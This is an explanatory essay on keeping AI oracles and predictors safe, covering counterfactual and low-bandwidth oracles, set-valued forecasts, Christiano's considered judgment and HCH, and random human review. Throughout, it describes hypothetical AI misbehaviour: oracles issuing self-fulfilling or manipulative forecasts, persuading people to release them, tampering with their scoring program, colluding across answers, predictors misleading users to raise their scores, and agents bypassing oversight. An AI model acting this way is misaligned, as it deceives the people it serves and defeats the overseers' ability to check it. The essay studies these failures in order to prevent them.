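Researchers call a forecast that affects its own subject a performative prediction. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such forecasts occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two. An AI predicted each choice, and the participants learned afterwards whether it had been right. The system made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because more people took two boxes. The participants may well have thought that the AI was getting better at predicting them. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. An arbitrary prediction can therefore be self-fulfilling, though not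 every prediction is.

There is less evidence about whether language models choose forecasts for their effects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The models' direct predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Training a model on its own behavioural record taught it some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting, which is a performative effect inside a single model. The models weren't choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, so the results are little evidence of whether an oracle would pick the bank run.

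### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that should be safe even under their pessimistic assumptions. In the first, called the counterfactual oracle, people read most of the answers but reward the oracle only for the ones they don't read.

The oracle gives an answer o about some quantity F that people can measure later, such as a share price in three months. Occasionally, at random, the system erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic program keeps a private copy, waits for the real value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

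R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if it didn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

Here g is any smooth function that curves upwards, and g′ is its slope. If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². An unread answer can't change F, so the oracle gets the most reward by minimising the squared error. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward for using a persuasive message to escape, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the message.

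Suppose the bank's depositors stay calm if they see no forecast, so the chance of failure is 0.20. In an erased episode, an answer of 20% has an expected loss of 0.16. An answer of 95% can't start a run because nobody reads it, so its expected loss is 0.7225. The oracle therefore answers 20%. When people do read that answer, they stay calm, and it turns out to be correct. If the system erases only one answer in a hundred, all the expected rewards shrink by the same factor, so 20% is still the best answer.

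The design works less well for a weaker bank. Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and a 95% chance if a published forecast is above 50%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 60%, depositors panic, and the chance of failure rises to 95%. The oracle didn't choose to cause a run, but its forecast caused one and is now far too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this kind of error with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the profits are 25 for the first company, 24 for the second, and so on down to 0. If people do see it, a company's profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error falls to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. A self-consistent forecast for that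 company would be 10.5, which the counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for giving.

### Limiting the oracle to a short list

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, keeps answers too short to be dangerous. People write a list L of answers they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the simplest version, it can only answer yes or no, and it seems unlikely that either answer could persuade someone to release the machine.

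People read every answer, so the reward can depend on what happens next. For a list of shares, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. With five shares, the best one earns 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0. The reward must also be episodic, which means that the oracle cares only about its next payment. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are safe one at a time and dangerous together.

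The design can handle questions with no obvious right answer. For example, people could ask the oracle which research project to fund, fund both its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They can judge this entirely subjectively.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers prevents long, manipulative messages but not self-fulfilling ones. Suppose the bank's oracle may say only "fail" or "survive", earns 1 for being right, and depositors run if it says "fail". Then "fail" is right 95% of the time and "survive" 80% of the time, so the oracle says "fail" and still causes the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke would rule this question out, because they recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives any answer. For the bank, the best answer is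 "survive" if the oracle stays silent and "fail" if it answers. People would have to know that a question meets this condition before asking it, which may be difficult with a subject they understand poorly enough to need an oracle.

### Objections to the two designs

Both designs fail if the oracle cares about later episodes. Very similar oracles will probably face very similar questions later, and an oracle that valued their rewards could use today's published answer to help them, even though it earns no reward for that answer. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't remove this motive. Builders can avoid the problem by choosing an objective that covers only a single answer, provided the oracle pursues that objective, but neither design ensures that it does.

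The counterfactual oracle also learns only from erased answers. If it needs 5,000 scored examples and the system erases one answer in a thousand, people must ask five million questions. Erasing answers more often speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer of the answers they wanted. Reading answers from a half-trained machine in the meantime probably isn't a serious danger in itself, since random answers are very unlikely to include a persuasive plea to release the machine.

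Giving a reward of zero for the answers people read can also cause problems. If the reward is minus the squared error, zero is a perfect score, so a naive learner might treat all its published answers as excellent. Builders can avoid this by skipping learning in those episodes. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in these terms and connects it with Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which applies the same idea to predicting a person's judgments. Builders could also train the oracle on historical data first and use erased answers only to keep it up to date. That makes learning much more efficient, but Hudson identifies historical training as one way to end up with an oracle that exploits its influence.

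A capable oracle might also tamper with the program that scores its erased answers, and nobody would be reading those answers to notice. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the program is secure. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. If several banks use separate oracles and erase answers at different times, each oracle may learn from a world in which people have read the others' forecasts. The banks could avoid this by agreeing to erase all the answers at once, but they would have to trust each other to keep the agreement.

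Low-bandwidth oracles can be dangerous when people combine their answers. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. If they can't check the first half before they get the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message.

Finally, the designs cover only some of the questions people want to ask. A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose answers a program can score later, without anyone having seen them. People can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if they test the treatment whenever the system erases the answer. This is manageable for share prices but much harder for the design of a new hospital.

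### Asking about each possible response

Some forecasts make themselves false by changing what people do. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers whether this could happen to a recognised oracle with significant influence on the stock market. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and infections stay low. If it is 50% or below, the government does nothing and infections rise, so no single forecast can be correct. But the forecaster can say that infections will be high without distancing and low with it, and both statements stay true after everyone has read them.

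Conditional forecasts create another form of the manipulation problem. Hudson describes a case in which plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports these chances honestly, the user chooses plan A and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for plan A, the user chooses plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false report doesn't lower its score, because nobody finds out whether plan A would have succeeded.

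Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable plan would raise every predictor's score equally, so no predictor gains by pushing the user towards it. If one predictor understates how good plan A is, another can report the truth, get the plan chosen and score higher than the first. The basic proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this objective made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that the models had already learned. A toy environment provides only limited evidence, but the experiment does test the remedy on trained models.

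### Announcing a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions, which ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Once people have read the answer, that assumption is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's freedom to choose between self-consistent answers by having it report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. The answers can still influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

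In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle answers 90%, they invest, everyone works hard, and the chance of success is 90%. If it answers 10%, enthusiasm fades and the chance is 10%. An answer of 80% is also self-consistent but unstable, because a small change in either direction would grow. The founder's question doesn't determine which of these three answers the oracle should give.

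It isn't enough to ask for a set that contains whatever happens after its announcement. The set containing only 10% passes this test, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have a choice. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 passes too, but it is useless. Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition. If C is the announced set and f(C) is the probability of success after people hear it, then

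C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The machine's answer is a set of probabilities, C. Readers may narrow C to any smaller set C′ and act on that. Whichever C′ they choose, the resulting probability must be in C, and every probability in C must result from some choice of C′.

Several sets may satisfy this condition, but one of them always lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. The proof treats the possible answers as a lattice, a collection in which any group of sets has a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set containing all of them. Adding probabilities to an answer never removes a possible reaction, so the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists.

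To find this set, the oracle first works out the probability of the outcome if it gave no answer, and puts that probability in the set. It then works out the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set, and adds those too. It repeats this step until nothing new appears. In some cases that would take infinitely many steps, so Heitzig has to use an approximation.

Suppose the banks' oracles may report only intervals, and that announcing an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range that its individual values would provoke. For the first bank, silence leads to a 20% chance of failure and announcing 20% changes nothing, so the oracle reports just 20%. For the weaker bank, silence leads to a 60% chance, but announcing 60% raises it to 95%, so the oracle reports "60% to 95%". This forecast remains correct even though depositors will still panic.

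The drawback is that the answer may be too wide to be useful, or may leave out a possibility people care about. In a numerical version of the startup story, Heitzig sets the chance of success without an answer at 40%. The smallest solution then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated points up to 40%. It contains neither 80% nor 90%, because a startup that begins at 40% drifts down towards the pessimistic outcome. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which includes every self-consistent number, but it returns 10% to 90%, from which a founder learns little more than that startups can succeed or fail.

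Someone also has to choose between the two rules, and in this example the choice decides whether the founder hears about the optimistic outcome. People can make that choice openly and in advance, which is better than leaving it to the oracle. But the oracle must also estimate how people would react to every answer it could give, although they will react only to the one it announces. Heitzig leaves open how to make those estimates.

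## How could a predictor find what a person would decide after long reflection?

The question-answering design relied on a deliberation that nobody could run, so its builders couldn't check the result or collect examples of it. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaces that deliberation with one that takes a real person a few days. Those few days can still amount to a very long reflection, because the person can consult a prediction of their own answer to any other question. A good enough predictor could learn to supply those answers from examples.

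Christiano wants a function J that returns the right answer to any question. A machine could then compute J("What should the machine do?") and act on the answer. He would settle for very good answers, because people could ask a machine that gave such answers to design a better one.

### Considered judgment

"Considered judgment" and "reflective equilibrium" are terms from moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls starts with moral judgments that people make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, then looks for general principles that fit them. Christiano's version covers all kinds of questions.

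The answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to other questions. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew, and the crew's competence depends on each member's competence. Knowing the right answers to all the related questions first would help.

In Christiano's definition, a person receives a question Q as a computer file of at most one gigabyte and has a few days to write an answer of up to the same size. They can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also put any question to J and get an immediate answer. R[J] is the function that maps each question to the person's answer when they have access to J. Everything else about those few days stays the same when Q or J changes.

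R[J] should be at least as good as J, since the person could copy J's answer. If reflection never changes J's answers, so that J = R[J], then J is a fixed point and gives the person's considered judgment.

### Why a fixed point exists

Some questions have no stable definite answer. Suppose the question is "What will you answer, yes or no?", and the person consults J and then writes the opposite of its output. J is allowed to answer at random. If it outputs yes with probability p, the person writes yes with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is 1/2.

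Other ways of responding to J also have a fixed point. The person's responses form a curve from the left edge to the right edge of a square graph, with J's probability of "yes" along the bottom and the person's up the side. The curve has no jumps, because a small change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the chance of anything the person might see. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

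Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this argument to any finite number of dimensions. By this theorem, every continuous map from a solid ball (or any shape that can be smoothly deformed into one) to itself leaves at least one point where it was. There are only finitely many files of up to a gigabyte, so a finite list of probabilities describes J completely and the theorem applies.

The theorem allows more than one fixed point. If the person always copies J, for example, the curve lies along the diagonal and every value of p is a fixed point.

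### What the definition can do

Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a chess position. If it is White's turn, the person lists the legal moves, usually a few dozen, and asks J whether White can force a win after each one. If J's answer is yes for any move, White can force a win. If it is Black's turn, the answer has to be yes for every move. The person answers without help only when the game is already over.

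This takes an afternoon, but it gives perfect answers if the person makes no mistakes. The answers about finished games are correct, so the answers about positions one move earlier are correct too, and so on back to the opening.

If two positions in a game can lead to each other, "White wins" might be the answer for each only because it is the answer for the other. The person can prevent this by asking whether White wins within forty moves, then within thirty-nine, and so on, so that the questions eventually run out. A set of questions that always runs out is called "well-founded".

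The person can use the same method to carry out a very long calculation, by doing one step and asking J for the result of the rest. They can also use it to search an enormous number of possibilities. For example, to find the best way to reach the moon, they could group proposals by energy source, ask J for the best in each group, and compare the winners.

Christiano also describes a quicker search, which he calls dangerous. The person thinks of a plan, asks J the original question ("What is the best plan?") and keeps whichever plan is better. Let ε be the tiny chance that the person thinks of the best plan unaided, and p the chance that J returns it. The person then gives the best plan with probability

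ε + (1 − ε)p

At a fixed point this must equal p, which is possible only if p = 1. Considered judgment therefore always finds the best plan, even if a person would think of it only once in a million years. "Best" here means the plan the person prefers when comparing them, so if the most persuasive plan is a terrible one, considered judgment is certain to find that plan instead.

### Training on random questions

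Christiano assumes a very good predictor that can also make reasonable predictions about itself. His first algorithm keeps a log, L, of questions and the answers that followed them. To compute J(Q), the system adds Q to the end of the log and takes the predictor's guess at the next entry:

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

In 1% of cases, the system also generates a random question, and a person spends a few days answering it with J's help. The system then adds the question and the person's answer to the log.

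If the predictor is perfect, its guess for any question matches what the person would write, so J = R[J]. Each consultation takes a single call to the predictor, so nobody has to work through the whole tree of questions about questions.

Almost all random files are gibberish. Suppose one in 100,000 contains a meaningful question, which is a generous estimate. The predictor could be wrong about every meaningful question and still be right 99.999% of the time. More training would hardly help, because at two days per deliberation, the person would work for almost 550 years, on average, before reaching a question that made sense.

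That question might also produce a strange answer. Christiano asks what someone would do if they tossed 100,000 coins and the results spelled out a sensible question about scientific method. The person might reasonably conclude that something suspicious was going on. The predictor would then learn how people answer questions in that situation, which is essentially impossible to test.

### Training on realistic questions

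In Christiano's second algorithm, the predictor also writes the training questions. In the log, a 0 comes before a question and its answer, and a 1 comes before a question alone. J(Q) is now Predict(L + 0 + Q).

In 99% of cases the system still makes a single prediction. In the other 1%, when someone asks a question Q₀, the procedure is:

1. The system computes J(Q₀).
2. It adds a 1 to the log and takes the predictor's guess at the next question, Q.
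3. A person spends a few days answering Q, consulting J along the way.
4. The system randomly picks one of the questions that J answered in steps 1 and 3, and calls it Q*.
5. It tosses a coin. On heads, it permanently records a 0, Q and the person's answer. On tails, it records a 1 and Q*.

For example, a town council might ask where to build a library. The predictor proposes a training question, such as how many people would walk to a library on Mill Street. While answering it, the person asks J how many people live nearby and how steep the hill is. Q* could be the council's question or either of the person's two questions. The log therefore fills with the kinds of questions J has to answer, and the predictor learns to propose more like them.

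If the predictions are good, the training questions have the same distribution as the questions J receives. Suppose people ask J nine questions in each deliberation. In the long run, 10% of the training questions will be like questions from outside, 9% like the ones people ask while answering those, 8.1% like the questions one level further down, and so on.

This solves the problem of gibberish and gives people real examples to learn from, which the question-answering design lacked. But a predictor that is right about nearly all of these questions could still be wrong about a rare but extremely important one.

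### Would a four-year-old's considered judgment be any good?

The fixed point of a person's answers may not be wise. A four-year-old's answers have a fixed point too, and Christiano admits that the child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. An adult who had only a few seconds for each question wouldn't do well either. A smarter being might see adults' considered judgment the way adults see the child's.

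Christiano replies that adults may have passed a threshold he calls universality. They know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and they have enough time to use the answer. He thinks the child would play chess terribly even with J's help, while an adult with it would probably play perfectly.

Chess supports the idea of a threshold, but it is a favourable example because adults can learn all the rules and recognise checkmate. Recognising the right economic policy is harder, and J can't help people do that unless they are already good at judging its answers. Christiano concedes that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail too. He still expects adults' considered judgment to be much wiser than they are.

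Some questions can't be answered without facts that the person doesn't have. For example, nobody can work out the exact mass of Mars by reflection alone. Christiano doesn't think this matters much when the question is what a machine should do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment.

### Answers that reproduce themselves

Suppose a piece of text, V, persuades anyone who reads it to answer their current question with V. If J answers every question with V, so does everyone who consults J. This is a fixed point. Christiano compares V to a virus.

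He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely. People can answer some questions without consulting J, and they probably wouldn't answer those with a complicated virus. It also isn't clear that any text has this power over people. But he takes milder versions seriously, since a misleading answer could spread through a network of related questions without copying itself exactly.

His main defence is for the person to scrutinise J's answers. Before reading an answer, they can ask J whether reading it might lead them to make a mistake. They can also repeat comparisons in different ways and divide the work into very small steps. These precautions assume that J's answers about safety are more trustworthy than the answers being checked, but if J answers everything with V, it will also use V to answer the question about safety.

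If scrutiny isn't enough, Christiano would focus on well-founded questions, where every chain of questions ends with someone who answers unaided. This prevents an answer from being supported only by itself, but a person could still find a persuasive but false answer during an ordinary search.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raises a related objection to several proposals, including some of Christiano's. A process that stops when its conclusions meet its own standards may settle on something stable but nasty, and mistakes make it more likely to settle too early. For example, someone trying to reconcile preserving cultures with individual freedom could make the task much easier by giving up one of the two, and the lost value probably wouldn't come back.

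Considered judgment has some protection against this because the person starts afresh with each question, still caring about both values even if J's previous answers ignored one of them. For that value to stay ignored, J's answers would have to persuade the person to drop it every time.

### Can checking remove errors faster than they arise?

Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where a correction step helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they make them.

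A simple model shows how much depends on the checking. Suppose each answer relies on ten answers from J, and any wrong answer that gets past the person ruins theirs. The person also makes a fresh mistake 1% of the time. If they catch 95% of J's wrong answers, the share of wrong answers, x, is roughly

x = 0.01 + 10 × 0.05 × x

which gives x = 0.02. Only about 2% of the answers are wrong, however long the chain of questions. If the person catches only 85%, each level starts out with at least 1.5 times as many errors as the one below it, and they accumulate until about 64% of the answers are wrong.

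Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a form of repeated checking with language models instead of people. One model produces an answer, several copies of a model vote on it, and the system tries again if too few approve. They used two tasks on which older OpenAI models often failed:

| Task | Failures without checkers | Failures among 1,000 approved answers |
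|---|---|---|
| Giving the correct answer to a maths problem when a user insists on a wrong one | 62% | 15.6% |
| Keeping a password secret from a customer | 22% | 3.2% |

Each answer needed approval from four of six checkers. On the maths problem, this cost 6.6 times as much as using no checkers. Watts and Sokol also proved that failures fall exponentially as spending rises if checkers approve of some safe answer more often than of any unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when there are enormously many possible answers.

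A virus would break that condition. Suppose checkers approve a sound answer 90% of the time and a very persuasive bad one 99% of the time, and only one proposed answer in a thousand is bad. If a hundred checkers must all approve an answer, about 93% of the accepted answers will be bad. Christiano makes a similar point about people in *Universality and security amplification*. If a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage a group project, showing it to ten copies of him would persuade all ten.

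### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) names the idea and defines it more briefly. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgment, though he saw many problems with it.

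People can't observe an endless chain of Hughs, but they can observe what the real Hugh says after consulting a predictor. Christiano calls a system that predicts those answers HCHᴾ, where P is the predictor. HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and he suspected it would fall short. He was more hopeful about a version that uses reinforcement learning.

A reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the chain ever ends. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer easy questions himself and divide hard ones into parts. To prove a theorem, Hugh might ask for proofs of three simpler results that together establish it. The copies who receive those requests can divide them again.

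It is unclear how much people can achieve this way. A reader called cousin_it asked about a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can put ten questions to people at the next level. That adds up to 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that such a group might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. The disagreement is about whether understanding that normally takes years to develop can be split among people who each have a day.

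The same reader worried about an answer that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution if the questions aren't well-founded. He said people would have to rule out bad solutions and shouldn't count on a method to find a good one by itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, criticized more broadly Christiano's later proposals for combining many limited agents into a more capable one. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, MIRI argues that his replies may answer one objection while making other difficulties worse, and that no concrete setup seems to make all parts of the scheme work together.

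### When is the process universal?

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano looks for a way to protect people from harmful arguments by dividing questions into pieces too simple to contain any. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it would be to come up if a well-meaning person chose questions at random:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability of choosing Q. "When did it happen?" is fairly simple by this measure, because it could come up in answering thousands of other questions. The hope is that people can keep dividing questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest harmful question.

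Ten people each writing a test question every thirty seconds could produce about two million a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain nothing harmful, but not that 10³⁰ do. He doesn't know where between those numbers the danger would begin.

Dividing questions can also make the answers worse. In an example from Wei Dai, a person can translate French well but can't explain how. If nobody is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. If the task is divided far enough, the group may know no French at all and be able to suggest only using a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses, provided the group can still learn to use expertise from outside. He leaves open whether people who see only simple questions could together reason about anything.

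*Towards formalizing universality* gives a preliminary definition of what they would have to achieve. Christiano compares a question-answering system, A, with a simpler computation, C, which might be a program that predicts harvests by a method nobody understands. Let E₁ be A's estimates, E₂ the estimates that people could reasonably attribute to C, and E an observer's own estimates. A dominates C in the observer's eyes if

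E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. In other words, the observer still trusts A after learning what both believe. If A expects a harvest of 30 tonnes and C expects 50, the observer should expect about 30. A family of systems is universal if it has a member that dominates each possible C. A four-year-old with access to J would fail this test, because most adults would trust a good forecasting program over the child.

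Whether a system is universal depends on the observer. If Paul knows something that Alice doesn't, a system that relies on Alice's judgment can't be universal from Paul's perspective. Christiano hoped that a better definition would avoid this, but he had no immediate way to find one.

He doesn't expect even an idealised version of HCH to be universal if the people in it can read any message, because some messages would probably make them behave badly. He would limit them to a range of messages that they can handle sensibly but that still allows every kind of reasoning. For practical systems, he thinks none of his suggestions is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

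## Can an AI safely act on what it predicts a person would say?

To train J, Christiano has a person answer a question in about 1% of cases and relies on the predictor alone in the rest. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he uses a similar arrangement to supervise machines that act, such as a program that buys and sells shares. Before each action, the machine has a very small chance of consulting a person. Whether or not it does, it follows its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. Christiano also calls this counterfactual oversight, and he compares it with three more familiar arrangements.

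| Arrangement | What the person does | Decisions needing a person's attention, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Nothing | 0 |
| Human in the loop | Tells the machine what to do each time | 10,000,000 |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and overrides the machine when necessary | Up to 10,000,000 |
| Human in the counterfactual loop | Reviews a random few | About 100 |

The last figure uses Christiano's example of a 0.001% chance of consulting someone, or one in 100,000.

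### What a hundred reviews cost

A person would need about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty working years, to make ten million decisions at one minute each. A hundred reviews at two hours each would take five working weeks. The reviewer has time to read the contract or ring a lawyer, because the answer can arrive long after the machine has acted. Christiano even suggests that a whole democracy could take the reviewer's place, since there would be time.

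The design includes a reviewer because nobody can write down everything that matters. Suppose the share-trading program buys anything it predicts will cost more tomorrow. The asset might be frozen, or the purchase might be illegal or unethical. A program that predicts a reviewer's response can detect such problems even if no programmer thought of them.

The number of reviews can't fall to zero, because reviewers who step in very rarely forget what they are supposed to be doing, and the predictor needs examples. If the predictor is good, a few reviews are enough for both purposes. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen examples of dropped boxes. Weaker predictors need more examples, though many similar machines can share them.

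Longer reviews are valuable because hurried ones can be nearly worthless. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, in which a classifier (an AI model that separates safe commands from risky ones) decides instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. People seem to pay more attention to larger questions, since users rejected 39% of the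 plans Claude showed them.

Christiano had proposed a similar test, in which people record the circumstances of a decision, let someone think about it at length, and see whether an AI or a hurried person better predicts the conclusion. Anthropic's study is evidence for replacing hurried approval, but the commands it tested were obviously dangerous, so it shows less about decisions that need long thought. The classifier also applies general rules about what users have authorised, and doesn't learn from random reviews of its own decisions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

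### Why the reviews have to be random

Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then put it to use. This can go wrong if the world changes in the meantime, or if the examples share some accidental feature that later cases lack. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes to keep training the system on a random sample of the cases it is already deciding. After the system makes each decision, a random draw determines whether a person will review it.

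If a hygiene inspector visits a restaurant every Tuesday, the cooks can be careful on Tuesdays and careless the rest of the week. If the inspector instead throws dice each morning to decide whether to watch a recording of the night before, the cooks can't be careful only on the nights the dice pick, because those nights are already over. Similarly, a learner can't tell which of its decisions a person will review if they are picked at random in a way it can't predict. Christiano concludes that if the learner behaves well on the training data, it must also behave well in use.

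The guarantee holds on average. Suppose a system makes n decisions and gets E of them wrong, and a person reviews each decision with probability q. The selection doesn't depend on whether the decision was right, so we would expect qn reviews with qE errors among them. That is an error rate of E/n, the same as the overall rate. If 100,000 of the ten million decisions are wrong, we would expect about one error in the hundred reviews.

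Random review is the counterfactual oracle's method applied to predicting a person, as Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. "Erasing" an answer means selecting it as a training example. As with the oracle, the prediction must not influence the label, so the reviewer can see the question but not the machine's answer. If the machine has already acted, its action may have changed the reviewer's opinion. For example, a reviewer will probably judge a share purchase more kindly after the price has doubled. It would be safest to give the reviewer only what was known before the decision.

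Delayed reviews create another difficulty, because predicting what a reviewer will say next month partly means predicting who will control the reviews by then. Wei Dai worries that a predictor might predict that a hostile agent will take over its training signal, and so start giving answers that suit that agent. He also asks whether an imperfect prediction of a person might be a good prediction of a human-like agent with non-human values.

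The random draw also doesn't force a machine to cooperate. Christiano says that a flexible autonomous system would have many opportunities to bypass people under any kind of oversight, so its builders must make this impossible or, more likely, ensure that it has no motive to try. He considers prediction a minor addition to a long list of things that can fail.

### Rare disasters

If ten of the ten million decisions are disastrous, the chance that a person reviews even one of them is about one in 10,000. A review wouldn't necessarily prevent the disaster either, because in Christiano's basic design the machine acts on its own prediction whether or not it consults anyone.

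A clean record is also weak evidence when it is short. A system that got 300,000 of 10 million decisions wrong, or 3%, would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 random reviews without an error. ARC has a rule of thumb never to assume that a model's average loss is low just because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

A predictor can have a good record on many thousands of predictions and still fail on the ones that matter. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor that is far better than people at forecasting some trivial detail. Its extra correct answers on that detail can offset completely wrong answers on important predictions. Suppose a person gets 900 out of 1,000 predictions right, including half of 200 trivial ones. A predictor that gets all 200 trivial ones right can make 100 errors elsewhere and still match the person's total. If only 50 of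 the predictions are important, it could get every one of them wrong.

Christiano thinks this would be very unnatural behaviour. One way to rule it out is to require the predictor to do at least as well as a team of itself and a person, because the team could fall back on human judgment for important decisions. He calls this approach "unsatisfying" but has no better one.

In *Low stakes alignment*, he later described the conditions in which average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain the system, and T the total number of decisions. His goal is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by an amount that grows no faster than

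ρk√T

Suppose there are ten million decisions, developers retrain after every hundred, and no decision can cost more than a penny. Ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall is about £3,200, compared with £100,000 at stake overall. If a single decision could lose £10 million, the same formula would give about £3 trillion, which offers no reassurance. Christiano adds that low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous together, because the situation could deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand.

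He defines a catastrophe, in *Learning with catastrophes*, as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. For this purpose, an average is the wrong measure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a product instead. If μ₁ is the chance that the first decision avoids catastrophe, μ₂ the chance that the second does, and so on, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

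μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, a system has only about a 0.005% chance of making ten million decisions safely, even though its average decision looks excellent.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. But the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero if the mentor's policy is of a kind the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones.

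As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, the basic idea is for that agent to carry on as usual in situations that resemble those the mentor has already advised on, and to ask in unfamiliar ones rather than at random. It asks before it acts, so the advice can prevent a disaster. But an agent that decides when to ask can also decide not to, while it can't avoid a random review. It seems sensible to use both, by having the agent ask before unfamiliar decisions and randomly reviewing the rest.

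### Act-based agents

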